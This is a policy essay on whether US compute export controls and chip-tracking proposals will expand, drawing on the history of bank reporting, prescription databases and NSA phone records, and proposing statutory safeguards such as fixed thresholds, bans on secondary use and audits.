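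The remote access rule already contains a similar safeguard, since it adds together the compute of linked data centers.

### Who searches the bank reports

When investigators worked with paper files and early computers, they used few of the reports that banks filed. Federal agencies looked at about 15,000 in the year to April 1991, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991). By April 1993 banks had filed nearly 50 million. A later GAO report, also titled *Money Laundering*, warned that the volume was making analysis difficult, expensive and slow.

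In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed about 4 million reports, more than 250 times the 1991 figure. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the newer one includes state and local police, and some systems record an access whenever a page loads. Even so, access grew far more than the number of reports did. FinCEN now keeps the reports in a central database that 327 law enforcement agencies can search directly, about half of them state or local. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the data into their own systems. Those agencies must keep logs in their systems, but FinCEN does not track what their staff do with the data.

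Nearly half of the agencies search cash reports as a standard step in every investigation or prosecution. They look for fraud, drug trafficking and organized crime as well as money laundering, and the system compares any name they enter with every report it holds.

Yet investigators open very few of the reports. Of the 167 million that firms filed between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement accessed about 5.4 percent through FinCEN's portal. In 2023, the only year for which GAO could count access through agencies' own systems as well, the share was under 3 percent.

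Critics cite these figures as proof that the system is wasteful, but 91 percent of agencies told GAO that the reports were important to their work, and officials said that even a search with no matches can be useful. The low percentage is only partly reassuring for privacy. Investigators never read the reports on most people, but those people are still in a database that police routinely search.

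The agencies that benefit from the reports have little reason to want fewer of them. About three-quarters told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and about half wanted a lower one. The agencies pay nothing for the reports, but each one costs the bank between $3.40 (a figure GAO derived from FinCEN's estimates) and $81 (the highest estimate from a bank). But about 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with reports of suspicious transactions instead.

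Congress told the Treasury to review the $10,000 reporting threshold by January 2022, and the Treasury missed the deadline. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) reported an October 2025 proposal to raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN in June that they were "deeply disappointed" by a proposed rule that left the thresholds alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee in September that he was working on increases, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported, but the threshold had not yet changed.

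Missing evidence makes reform harder. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, says nobody can find the statistics that a 2021 law requires on how bank reports are used. That is slightly overstated, because the Justice Department began sending the Treasury annual reports in 2022. But GAO found that the second annual report contained no measure of what the cash reports had achieved.

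### The $200 order

In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold to $200 in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. Its order, *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025), applied to money services businesses, which cash checks, exchange currency and wire money. FinCEN issued it under a 1988 drug law that allows temporary orders for particular areas. Such orders could originally last up to 60 days. The Patriot Act raised the limit to 180 days, and FinCEN can renew the orders.

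Esperanza Gomez Escobar, who owns a small San Diego money services business called Novedades y Servicios, sued to block the order. Many of her customers have no bank account and come in to cash their paychecks. She said the order covered about 99 percent of her monthly transactions, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026). She estimated that the forms would take 14 to 17 extra hours a day. In the one week the order applied to her, she lost at least half of the customers she explained it to, according to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026). A competitor outside the covered area was a five-minute drive away.

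In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the order in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority that the order was probably a rule rather than an order, because it covered every such business in an area with more than a million residents, and that FinCEN should therefore have asked for public comment first. The majority also found that FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost of compliance. FinCEN's only evidence on the point was a redacted draft memo dated "March XX". Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought Escobar had not proved that the order would cause her irreparable harm.

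The injunction protects businesses only in San Diego and Imperial counties. The privacy group Papers, Please! (2026) notes that the government appealed an injunction in a similar Texas case. The group also regrets that the courts did not decide whether the order was an unreasonable search or consider customers' rights. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore restricts how FinCEN can lower the threshold but sets no minimum, so FinCEN could try again to lower it to $200 after taking comments and estimating the costs.

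Meanwhile, FinCEN replaced the order three times. The September 2025 version raised the threshold to $1,000 but extended the order to Arizona, and the March 2026 version added New Mexico, according to Orrick (2026). The latest version runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) lists only counties in Texas and New Mexico, so FinCEN seems to have dropped California and Arizona. But two of the New Mexico counties, one containing Albuquerque and the other bordering Colorado, are more than 200 miles from Mexico.

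FinCEN has also put its power to issue local orders to a new use. Since February 2026, banks and money transmitters in the counties around Minneapolis and Saint Paul have had to report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more. According to National Law Review's *FinCen Renews its Focus on Minnesota* (2026), the aim is to find fraud against government benefit programs. The reports include the recipient's date of birth, telephone number and email address, and whether the money came from a government contract or benefit. When FinCEN renewed the order in August, it kept an exemption for some low-risk senders but ended a temporary concession that had let banks report less information.

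FinCEN does not always lower thresholds. In 2020 it proposed lowering the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. It withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Keely's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) confirms that the $3,000 threshold remains.

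Bank reporting now covers more people, collects more data and serves more purposes than it did in the 1970s.

### Prescription databases

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares AI chips to addictive medicines, a comparison that also needs testing against history. People other than doctors can search the databases where pharmacies record sales of these medicines, and many of the databases have grown.

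New York passed a law in 1972 to record who received the most tightly controlled prescription drugs. Patients and doctors challenged it, but the Supreme Court upheld it in Whalen v. Roe (1977), partly because few people could see the data. Seventeen health department employees and 24 investigators had access. The state kept the records in a locked room, processed them on a computer with no outside connection and destroyed them after five years. In the first 20 months, it used the data in only two investigations of particular patients.

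Every state now has a prescription database, and most share records with other states. Some databases also cover drugs that federal law does not control, and Nebraska's has collected records of almost all prescriptions since 2018. Since 2013, New York has required doctors to check its registry before prescribing most controlled drugs.

Much of this growth helps patients, because doctors can see when someone already takes opioids and avoid prescribing a dangerous combination. Police also sometimes had access first. California's program began in 1939 as a tool for narcotics officers, and doctors got access much later.

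Many states let police obtain prescription records for an active investigation without a judge's approval, while others require a warrant or court order. In 2013 a Utah detective investigating medicines missing from ambulances looked up the prescriptions of all 480 employees of a fire department. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription fraud but later dropped the charges. The two men sued the detective and lost, because the appeals court found that no clearly established law forbade the search. Utah's legislature had already changed the law in 2015 to require a warrant.

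Federal agents can sometimes avoid such state rules. Oregon required a court order, but the Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records using administrative subpoenas, which its own officials issue. A trial judge ruled in 2014 that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling without deciding the constitutional question and held that federal subpoena law overrode Oregon's requirement.

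The First Circuit did reach the constitutional question in a 2022 New Hampshire case, ruling that patients have no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records when the DEA subpoenas them. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on phone locations may give patients a better argument.

The comparison with medicines still supports Alexander's case for registering chip factories and data centers, because those registers would contain nothing like a patient's file. But it is a poor argument for a central list of people who rent compute, because that list would be much closer to the prescription databases that state governments opened to more users and that federal agents can search without a warrant.

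### Systems that shrank

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013. A federal privacy board then reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

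In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the NSA relied on to collect phone records in bulk did not authorize the program. The law was due to expire on 1 June, so even the program's supporters needed a vote in Congress to keep any of it. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June, and bulk collection ended that November. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to obtain records of calls connected to a particular suspect.

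The replacement still produced more than 500 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from only 40 targets. The NSA shut it down in early 2019 after technical problems caused the agency to receive records it was not entitled to. Congress let the authority lapse in 2020. The program ended because a leak made it public, it had produced little of value, and its legal authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

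Company-ownership reporting shrank for different reasons. A law that Congress passed in 2021 required about 32 million existing companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Small businesses objected to the cost and the penalties, and some sued. In March 2025 the Treasury, under a new administration that wanted less regulation, exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

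The Treasury narrowed the requirement by regulation but left the statute in place, so a later administration could widen the requirement again without a new law.

A dropped rule can return, as happened in banking. In December 1998, US regulators proposed "Know Your Customer" rules under which banks would build a profile of each customer's normal transactions. More than 250,000 people and organizations sent comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the plan in March 1999. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required identity checks on new accounts, and banks now also look for transactions that do not fit a customer's usual pattern.

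A serious cyberattack from rented servers could likewise give Commerce a reason to revive its 2024 proposal for identity checks in the cloud.

### Compute rules from 2021 to 2026

The record for compute is much shorter, and the rules have moved in both directions:

| Date | What widened | What narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | An order calls for identity records on foreign cloud customers | |
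| January 2024 | Commerce proposes adding reports on large AI training runs | The proposal leaves out national identification numbers |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would require chip licenses almost worldwide | The AI training reports lose their legal basis |
| May 2025 | BIS warns chip sellers about clouds that train models for Chinese companies | BIS sets aside the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Sellers of certain chips to China must list remote users | |
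| March to June 2026 | | Drafts of the Chip Security Act soften the tracking duty and drop workload checks |
| November 2026 | Foreign data centers need to know who owns their business customers | BIS repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The clearest attempt at mission creep came in 2024, when the Commerce Department tried to use an order against cyberattacks to collect reports on who was training large AI models. The attempt failed because the presidency changed hands, so nobody had to show that the reports were a bad idea.

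The new administration also dropped the Diffusion Rule, which it considered a burden on American companies and on relations with allies. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and based export reviews on the destination, the amount of compute and the buyer's security, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. Nvidia and several foreign governments had opposed it. Lawmakers softened the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act after the chip industry complained that it was burdensome and untested.

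Critics can point to a lower threshold as apparent evidence of tightening. The Diffusion Rule let companies export small orders without a license, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per recipient each year. WilmerHale notes that the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half that allowance and expects the new threshold to affect more companies.

But the two numbers measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted all the chips a buyer received, whoever used them, while the remote access rule counts only the compute a data center supplies to companies from restricted countries.

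If a university in India bought 2,000 H100s for its own researchers, it would have exceeded the old allowance, but it needs no license under the remote access rule because it supplies nothing to Chinese companies. A data center in India that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company now needs a license, even though its purchase would have fit within the old allowance. The lower number therefore tightens control over Chinese customers but does not show that BIS now controls more of the world's chips.

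Monitoring is, however, wider than it was under the rules in force in 2021. Data centers abroad then had no export-control reason to ask ordinary business customers who owned their companies, but many now do. BIS also now receives lists of remote users and monthly shipment reports. This growth has come through export controls aimed mainly at China, while broader plans for identity checks and AI reporting have stalled.

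BIS can also extend the remote access rule. According to WilmerHale, it can add countries to the five that already need a license for advanced chips, and it can tell individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to certain people or places.

New uses of the data are harder to judge. No public report shows BIS using these records for anything other than export enforcement, but the oldest records are less than a year old, and bank reports took decades to become a routine search tool.

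### What went with growth

Comparing the systems gives some idea of which features matter:

| System | Direction | Who can change its reach | Where the data is | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | Grew | Treasury, Congress | FinCEN's database | None |
| Border orders | Wider area at first, later narrower; higher threshold | FinCEN | FinCEN's database | 180 days, renewable by FinCEN |
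| Prescription databases | Grew | States | State databases | Usually none |
| Bulk phone records | Ended | Congress | NSA until 2015, then phone companies | Yes, renewable only by Congress |
| Company-ownership reports | Shrank | Treasury, Congress | FinCEN's database | None |
| Remote access rule | Too new to say | BIS | Mostly companies, with some reports to BIS | None |

Ease of searching is the factor most clearly linked to new uses of monitoring systems. Once investigators could search bank reports and prescriptions from their desks, they did so far more often, and each extra search took almost no effort. Central storage makes searching easier, because an agency does not have to approach each bank or pharmacy separately. But the NSA stored phone records centrally, and Congress still ended that program, so central storage does not guarantee growth.

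An agency with the power to set a threshold can expand monitoring or narrow it. FinCEN used that power to lower a threshold to $200 without seeking public comment, and the Treasury used it to exempt millions of companies within weeks. People who worry that monitoring will grow can therefore expect such a rule to change with each administration. Even if nobody adjusts the threshold, inflation or cheaper chips can widen the rule's reach.

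An expiry date seems to have helped only when someone outside the agency had to approve an extension. The border orders expire every 180 days, but FinCEN renews them itself, whereas the phone program needed Congress to extend it. Opposition also worked better when the costs fell on many businesses that could organize. Chipmakers and small companies have won changes to the law, while the migrants and low-income workers who cash checks near the border have relied on a few shop owners and their lawyers.

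The remote access rule shares some features with monitoring systems that expanded. An agency set its threshold, nothing adjusts the threshold as chips improve, and the rule has no expiry date. But companies keep most of the records, so officials can't yet search them all at once. The optional federal record in the Chip Security Act would create a central file, though mainly of data center companies.

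These comparisons can't support a firm prediction. Six systems are too few to separate the effect of central storage from the effects of cheap computers, public fear and party politics. Most are also well-known American cases, and people are more likely to remember monitoring systems that expanded than ones that didn't. Two of the cases are not independent, because the September 2001 attacks led to both the growth of bank reporting and the creation of the phone program.

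The growth of a monitoring system also doesn't prove that the first step caused the later ones. Congress would probably have required identity checks at banks after September 2001 even if the Bank Secrecy Act had never existed. The existing reports and compliance departments made that easier, but no one can tell from the history by how much.

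## Whether narrow rules can hold

A compute rule can cover few people at first and many later, as the $10,000 threshold for bank reports did. The remote access rule of November 2026 starts at 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of compute supplied to companies from China and other restricted countries. Judging how narrow that is requires converting the threshold into chips and dollars and estimating what it will cover in ten years.

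### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center exceeds the threshold when it supplies restricted companies with 758 of them, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. At $40,000 a chip, they cost about $30 million. Running all year at 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the 10^25 FLOPs at which a developer must notify the European Commission, and about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's revoked order.

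Some of these inputs are more reliable than others:

| Input | Value | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of an H100 | 15,832 | Good; it follows from Nvidia's published speed |
| Peak speed | 990 trillion operations a second | Good; also Nvidia's figure |
| Price of a chip | $40,000 | Rough; at $25,000 the total is $19 million, and neither figure includes buildings, networks or power |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40 percent | An assumption; 30 to 50 percent gives about 7 to 12 × 10^24 operations a year |

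The number of chips needed to exceed the threshold also depends on the chip model. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s. Four of Nvidia's largest B300 racks, which hold 72 chips each, are enough. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the new threshold for restricted companies corresponds to about 1 megawatt of compute, though the 10-megawatt figure described a whole site.

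TPP measures capacity, which is an imperfect guide to what a customer can build. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for one week can perform about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, and its provider exceeds the threshold. If the company rents 700 for three years, it can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimated total used to train GPT-4, but the provider stays below the threshold.

A data center with less than 12 million TPP can't exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are, unless it is linked to other sites. But the test that BIS reads into its October 2023 rule, whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's compute, has no minimum size. A site with 20 H100s that rents 11 of them to a Chinese company would meet this test, although those 11 chips are only 1.5 percent of the threshold.

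The 2024 proposal for identity checks covered far smaller customers, including someone abroad renting a $5 server. In *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), the law firm Akin read the proposal as requiring providers to identify the beneficial owner of every account, American or foreign. Americans' accounts were exempt from verification, but Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024) explains that an account would lose the exemption if a foreign beneficial owner joined it. A web designer in Ohio who took on an equal partner in Toronto could therefore have made her $5 server subject to the identity checks.

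The remote access rule is much narrower, but its threshold protects small customers less than it seems to. The threshold determines which data centers have to ask questions, and a large data center may then have to question every business customer to find the restricted ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure total processing performance (TPP) "across their entire customer base". A Danish company that rents one chip from a large data center may have to explain who owns the company, which it may not have to do at a small data center.

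### How a fixed threshold ages

As chips get cheaper, the cost of buying enough of them to reach the 12 million TPP threshold falls. The table shows this cost if it falls 30 percent a year, as Scott Alexander estimates, and if it falls more slowly or more quickly.

| Annual fall in price | Cost now | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $30 million | $9.9 million | $3.3 million |
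| 30 percent | $30 million | $5.1 million | $860,000 |
| 40 percent | $30 million | $2.4 million | $180,000 |

At any of these rates, data centers now below the threshold would grow past it, and their operators would have to start asking customers to identify their owners.

Thresholds in FLOPs also become outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs in 2017, and more than 200 by the time the article appeared. It describes one solution, from California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, the cost test would have kept smaller developers exempt.

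### Why raising the threshold may not be enough

A cost test protects small developers, but it depends on cheap models being safe, which better algorithms make less likely. The journal article cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model five years later with about 10^24 FLOPs. With chip prices also falling by 30 percent a year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $170,000.

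Trends this steep may not last five years. Even at half the rate, though, a fixed threshold for dangerous models would apply to more and more developers who pose no new danger, while a model as capable as the ones it was written for could stay below it. Officials worried about small companies would want to raise the threshold, and those worried about dangerous models would want to lower it.

Biden's order already set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOPs, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialized model might help someone design a pathogen without needing much compute. One server with eight H100s can perform that many operations in a year. A university laboratory could easily own such a server, so a rule of this kind would reach ordinary researchers.

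*The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives two further reasons that officials might look below the main threshold. Developers can improve a finished model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute would, so a cautious regulator might start oversight early to leave a margin. Some scholars also want to monitor smaller customers to catch developers who split a large run into parts. Egan and Heim's regional totals name no one, so they would be a less intrusive way to look for gaps, but they would not identify a developer who split a run.

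The dilemma is milder for export controls. Their main aim is to keep Chinese companies from catching up with American ones, which depends on the size of the Chinese companies' clusters relative to the leaders'. Suppose BIS replaced its threshold of 12 million TPP with one of $30 million of hardware. If the price of compute fell 30 percent a year, then after five years restricted companies could rent about six times as much without a license as they can now. But the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to May 2024. If growth continued at even half that pace, a sixfold increase would leave those companies further behind than they are today. BIS could therefore raise its threshold regularly and still pursue its main aim, unless it wanted to stop a specific military use that requires a fixed amount of compute.

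A threshold could also adjust automatically, as tax brackets do with inflation. The journal article discusses "effective compute", which would count FLOPs at the efficiency of a chosen year, but finds no agreed way to calculate it. An index based on chip prices would be simpler, because prices are easier to observe than the quality of algorithms. It would suit export controls better than it would suit rules about dangerous models.

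### What officials might demand

How narrow a rule is depends only partly on how many customers it covers. A rule that covers a few customers can still be very intrusive if it lets officials read their data. The table ranks the main demands from least to most intrusive.

| Demand | What it reveals or allows | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of compute sold | The size of the market in a region, without names | Egan and Heim |
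| Identity of large customers | The company behind a large rental, which is usually in the billing records already | Egan and Heim; the remote access rule requires a version of it |
| Chip location | Where a machine is, often through a continuing connection to it | Supporters of the Chip Security Act |
| Workload logs | When a customer trains a model, for how long and on what scale | Heim and colleagues, if the provider keeps the logs |
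| Content | Code, training data and unfinished models | Plan A, preferably through proofs that hide the data |
| Remote shutdown | Control over whether a customer can compute | Plan A, eventually |

The order of identity and location is debatable. A timing check reveals less about people than a company's name does, but the name is already on file, while the check needs a connection that could later carry other data. Remote shutdown comes last because it gives someone else power over the machine, even if it reveals nothing.

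Most defenders of customer verification do not propose inspecting customers' content. Cloud customers would not trust a provider that read their code, and Egan and Heim think large training runs can be found without reading it. Supporters of chip tracking generally do not call for remote shutdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", as quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That does not require a cloud customer's name or a record of what a chip is doing. Plan A goes furthest because neither the United States nor China would take the other's word for what its data centers were running.

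The Center for Democracy & Technology cares less about the kind of data collected than about how the government gets it. It would let providers keep limited identity records but not automatically send customer reports to the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes any mandatory tracking mechanism because attackers might exploit it. Many libertarians reject all identity checks on individuals, though the specialist who advised the US government accepts some checks and objects mainly to heavy control of compute.

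People in this debate agree more than the public argument suggests. Apart from Plan A's supporters, hardly anyone wants officials to inspect content or switch off chips, and on Lu's reading of the Constitution, the main legal barrier also concerns content. The remaining disputes are about names, locations and logs, where the result depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

### Limits on who is covered

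Writing a threshold into a statute would address the fear that an agency will quietly lower it. Neither current measure does this. BIS set the 12 million TPP threshold in the remote access rule and can change it. The Chip Security Act applies to every exported advanced AI chip, so it has no minimum quantity.

Official advice is a much weaker limit than a statute. In January 2009 BIS advised that cloud computing was outside its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Almost 18 years after the first advice, BIS narrowed that position by issuing a rule, without a vote in Congress.

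The rule also took effect before the public could comment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends that lawmakers consider this procedure for updating thresholds, because slow updates have made some definitions of new technology useless or harmful. A fast procedure would also help an agency that wanted to cover more people. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can move the threshold in either direction.

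Congress could let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raise the threshold quickly but require a new law to lower it. Price changes would still widen the rule if BIS did nothing, so the statute would also need to adjust the threshold automatically as prices change. A later Congress could repeal both provisions, but its members would have to vote publicly to do so.

A rule that covered only companies would protect hobbyists, journalists and dissidents. The remote access rule is only partly limited in this way. Only compute supplied to restricted companies counts toward the threshold, but the screening also covers people in restricted countries who own or control a customer. Jones Day describes the rule itself as covering entities that such individuals own or control, which is broader than the headquarters test other law firms report. A German company whose main shareholder lives in Shanghai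 may therefore have to disclose information about a private person. The Chip Security Act's requirements apply to the chip, so it makes no exception for an individual owner abroad.

A company-only rule could fail if a restricted company paid its employees to rent chips in their own names. BIS might then extend the checks to everyone, or it could cover individuals only when they rent more chips than a private person would plausibly need. Such a threshold would catch the scheme without affecting someone who rents eight chips for a week. It works for large AI projects but not for cybercrime, because an attacker needs only one cheap server.

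### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Leaving records with providers answers the objection to a central database. Under the remote access rule, data centers and chip sellers keep most of the information, but they must be ready to show BIS their screening, which BIS can request without a judge's order. BIS also receives filings about recommender systems and monthly shipment reports. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the shipment reports are due on the first business day of the following month.

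The Chip Security Act could create a more centralized system, because it would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), firms involved in producing, selling or transferring advanced AI chips would also have to give Commerce information on request, even if they needed no export license. The office expects firms to have this information readily available, which keeps the cost low but also means that Commerce could ask for it often.

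A stronger version would require a subpoena naming the customer or the chip, and let the company challenge it before handing anything over. Officials could still get around this limit by requiring companies to report the same information routinely. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict routine reports too, perhaps to failed location checks and customers above a high threshold.

Deleting documents once a provider has checked them would protect them from thieves. But the remote access rule gives companies a reason to keep them, because a seller that can't show what it learned about a data center's customers risks being presumed to have known about a forbidden use. Export regulations also generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so a cautious company will keep everything.

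BIS could let companies keep only the date, method and result of each customer check, and state that this record is enough. Permission to delete the rest would not by itself reassure a company that might later have to prove its innocence. BIS could later withdraw this safeguard by changing the rule, but companies could not recreate documents they had already destroyed. The drawback is that investigators would lose some evidence if a customer had used a forged document.

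Deletion is easier for chip locations. Once a reading confirms that a chip is in Malaysia, nobody needs the exact timing data to prove that it is not in China. The March text of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, required a report to BIS only when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and allowed reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism first. The June amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), provides only that the final rule "may include" such a report. It also directs Commerce to be flexible in countries with privacy laws or data localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data in the country. A system that deleted successful readings would fit these provisions, but none of them requires deletion.

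### Bans on new uses and kill switches

A ban on secondary use would stop officials from searching compute records for unrelated purposes, such as tax or immigration cases. Neither the chip-tracking measure nor the customer-verification measure is known to contain one. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license information from the public, but this confidentiality protects business secrets more than it limits other government agencies.

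One supporter is already proposing a new use for the data. Rehman wants the Chip Security Act's optional record to become compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. Treaty inspectors might need that record, but Congress would be approving a database for catching smugglers. Supporters of a treaty should have to justify its data collection separately.

The weak point of such a ban is usually an exception for crime or national security, which can cover almost any search. Congress would need to list the permitted uses, require agencies to log every search, and bar prosecutors from using improperly obtained records, because otherwise an official who broke the rule might still win the case.

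The June version of the Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, but a single sentence could be added to ban them. The remote access rule doesn't need such a ban because it doesn't require any mechanism on chips.

Even if the law banned government mandates, manufacturers could still impose controls themselves. Nvidia required many foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software without any law requiring it, and a manufacturer could do the same with remote shutdown. Officials could encourage this informally while claiming to have ordered nothing. Congress could forbid officials to seek or use remote shutdown, and customers could insist on contracts that rule it out, although small cloud companies have little leverage over Nvidia. The most reliable protection is to build the timing check without a stop command, so that it can't disable a chip until someone changes the chip's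 firmware.

### Expiry dates, public counts and audits

Libertarians who might tolerate temporary controls want to know when the controls would end. The remote access rule has no expiry date, and the published drafts of the Chip Security Act are not known to contain one for the main tracking requirement. An expiry date would offer little protection if BIS could extend it, as FinCEN has repeatedly done with its border orders.

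Requiring Congress to vote on renewal would be stronger, but the vote could become a formality. The Chip Security Act is moving through Congress with the annual defense bill. If lawmakers renewed the tracking duty in that same bill, few would risk defense spending to oppose it. A separate vote, after a public report on what the system had achieved, would give opponents a fairer chance.

Published counts would help the public see whether officials used the records as promised. The Congressional Budget Office reports that BIS would have to tell Congress how effective the chip security mechanisms were. That report would cover smuggling, but a privacy report would need to include the number of requests BIS made, customers it identified, searches by other agencies, and cases that followed. It should also include the number of legitimate customers whom data centers turned away, because being unable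 to rent a chip harms them even if no official ever opens their files.

Agencies can weaken these reports by combining categories or moving the details into a classified annex. Some grouping is reasonable when there are only a few cases, since an exact count might reveal who was under investigation. The law could set the categories and allow ranges for small numbers.

Outside audits address a different suspicion, that the published numbers are wrong or that staff ignore the rules. The Chip Security Act allows audits at customers' sites, but those check data centers. Neither measure is known to assign an outside auditor specifically to check how BIS uses the data. Congress could give that job to the Government Accountability Office or to Commerce's inspector general, and either would need access to the search logs.

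Limited resources constrain both officials and auditors. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act would require ten extra full-time employees at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people are unlikely to study thousands of customers by hand, which offers some protection, but not a lasting one, because software can search a central record without many staff. The small budget could also leave nobody to maintain the logs that auditors need.

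Here is how the two measures compare as of 4 December 2026:

| Safeguard | Remote access rule | Chip Security Act (drafts of March and June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in statute | No; BIS sets it | No minimum quantity |
| Companies only | Partly; checks can extend to individual owners | No; it follows the chip |
| Records stay with companies, released under legal process | Mostly kept by companies, but BIS can ask without a judge's order and gets some regular reports | Depends on the method; Commerce may keep its own record |
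| Deletion after verification | No; companies have strong reasons to keep files | Not required |
| Ban on secondary use | None known | None known |
| Ban on kill switches | Not needed, since it requires no mechanism on chips | Weak; Congress does not order one or forbid one |
| Expiry date | None | None known for the main duty |
| Published request counts | None known | Reports to Congress on effectiveness, with no known count of requests |
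| Outside audit of the agency | None known | None known; site audits check data centers |
| Limit on asking about customers' customers | No; data centers may need to ask | Not a focus; the act mainly concerns where chips are and who receives them |

### The customer's customers

The last row shows the remote access rule at its broadest. Suppose a Norwegian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch company, which trains a translation model and sells access to 5,000 businesses. One of those businesses is headquartered in Shanghai. Since the rule can apply when a customer merely provides AI models to a restricted company, the data center may need a license. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count toward the threshold or only the share that serves the Shanghai business.

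The Dutch company knows who its customers are, but the data center's operator doesn't. A cautious operator might demand the full customer list, which would expose 5,000 businesses in order to find one. It could instead ask the Dutch company to certify whether it supplies any restricted companies and, if so, roughly how much compute they use. The Dutch company would then not have to share its customers' names.

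BIS could encourage the second approach by accepting a certificate unless the data center had specific reasons to doubt it. If a customer lied, BIS could investigate that customer without collecting everyone else's records. Companies can't yet be confident that a certificate would be enough. *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule* warns that even a customer's name, address and certified end use may no longer satisfy the rule, and that sellers may need reliable information on ownership and intended computing. Of the rule's gaps, this one threatens the most people with no connection to China, and BIS could close it while keeping the 12 million TPP threshold.

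The press does not appear to have covered any public comment on the rule as of 4 December 2026, about two weeks into a comment period that runs until 19 January. In the final version, BIS could accept certificates, define how to count compute for separate customers, shorten the list of records, and set a minimum size for the 50 percent test. It can't bind its successors or prevent Congress from opening the records to other agencies. A lasting ban on secondary use or on lowering the threshold would have to come from Congress, where the Chip Security Act is nearly final. According to Eastland, the bill is already past the stage when the White House usually lobbies for last changes, so any new safeguard would probably have to wait for a later law.
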